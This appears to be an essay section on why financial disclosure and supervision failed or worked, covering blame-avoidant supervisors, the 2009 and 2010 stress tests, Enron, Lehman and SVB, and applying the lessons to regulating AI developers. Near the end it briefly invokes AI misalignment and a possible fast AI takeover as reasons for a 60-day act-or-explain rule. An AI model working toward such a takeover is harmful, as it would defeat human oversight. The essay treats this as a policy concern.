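In *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*, a newspaper column on AI and bank supervision, Seru explains why supervisors are tempted to put off acting on a problem. If they act and turn out to be wrong, politicians and the bank criticize them. If they wait, the problem may go away, or may surface so much later that nobody in particular is blamed. Suppose an official receives 4 units of blame for a false alarm and 1 unit for a failure after waiting. The official then minimizes expected blame by waiting until the chance of failure exceeds 80%, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The public would want action at a much lower probability. Seru suggests using AI to flag worsening risks and requiring supervisors who still choose to wait to explain why.

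### The 2009 stress tests

The American stress tests of 2009 are the best evidence that publishing bad news about a bank doesn't inevitably destroy it. It is still reasonable to worry that it will, because SVB's announcement of 8 March set off the run.

In early 2009 investors didn't know which big banks could survive the recession. Regulators tested the 19 largest against the same two economic scenarios and estimated each bank's losses through 2010. On 7 May they published the results bank by bank. The estimated losses in the worse scenario totaled about $600 billion, and ten banks together needed about $75 billion in new capital. Those banks had six months to raise it, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they couldn't. Nearly all of them raised the money privately, and the panic eased.

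Investors learned something from the stress test results, even though they had been watching these banks closely. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Share prices moved according to how far each bank's shortfall differed from what investors had expected.

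The promise of capital probably mattered as much as the published numbers, because a bank with a shortfall was certain to be able to fill it. In July 2010, European regulators gave 91 banks a mild test with little money behind it. They found a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion, and Ireland's two largest banks passed. The results reassured people for about four months, until Ireland needed an international rescue in November.

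The American success is limited evidence. The government was supporting banks in several other ways, so nobody can say how much the tests contributed. The tests also began after the crisis did, so they are an example of disclosure calming a panic, not preventing one. And regulators could express every bank's weakness in dollars, while misalignment in AI has no common unit. The closest AI equivalent to a backstop might be an older, well-tested model that customers could switch to while the developer repaired the new one. That would give companies less to lose by admitting a fault, and officials less to lose by acting on the admission.

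### Is mandated disclosure a mistake?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers should mostly give up on disclosure. They say it works only if lawmakers identify the right information, companies present it clearly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. All three jobs are difficult, and people usually don't read the documents because each one is too long and there are far too many.

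They also explain why lawmakers keep passing such laws. Disclosure looks cheap, offends neither supporters of free markets nor supporters of regulation, and lets legislators say they have done something. This argument is uncomfortable for anyone who favours AI disclosure on the grounds that it appeals to people with different fears, since a measure can be widely popular because it demands so little.

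In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied a range of disclosure policies and concluded that some work and some don't, for reasons lawmakers can plan around. For a policy to work, the information has to reach people when they are making a decision, in a form they can use at once. They must want to act on it and have a real alternative. The disclosing company must then notice that their choices have changed and find it worthwhile to improve.

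Their well-known example is the hygiene grade in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants, which diners see before they sit down. An influential study attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning to the grades. But in 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the result didn't hold up with better data, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison. The conditions still make sense, but the evidence for them is weaker than it once seemed.

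Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing mainly about patients, borrowers and shoppers, whereas a state AI office has staff whose job is to read the reports. But SVB's supervisors were also specialists, and they had trouble even though they kept reading. Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions fit SVB's case better. Its depositors could act on bad news only by withdrawing their money, which didn't give the bank a chance to improve. The banks in the 2009 stress tests, by contrast, had a deadline, a target and a source of money.

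### Where each warning failed

The table classifies the cases by what went wrong first. This required some judgement, especially for Enron, whose filings were both hard to read and dishonest.

| Case | What failed first | What else failed | Time from a clear sign to the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Interpretation | Candour, and coverage of the partnerships | About a year |
| Mortgage securities | Interpretation | Candour | About two years |
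| Lehman's Repo 105 | Candour | Response, by the auditor | About three months |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Response | Interpretation by investors, and coverage before 2021 | About a year |
| 2009 stress tests | Nothing | — | The crisis had already begun |

Stiffer penalties for false reports would have helped most with Lehman and somewhat with Enron. They would have done nothing about SVB, which reported its damaging figures accurately, or about the belief that house prices wouldn't fall. Lawmakers who respond to every failure by demanding more honest or more detailed reports will therefore fix only some of the problems.

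Lack of time was not the first failure in any of these cases. People who read the disclosures usually had months to act, which a fast AI takeover would not allow. Even when there is time, someone has to be required to act. A law could require the office to either restrict a model or send the legislature its written reasons for waiting once a serious finding about the model has stayed open for 60 days. Under a similar rule, SVB's supervisors would have had to make that choice about the bank's liquidity in January 2022, fourteen months before the run.
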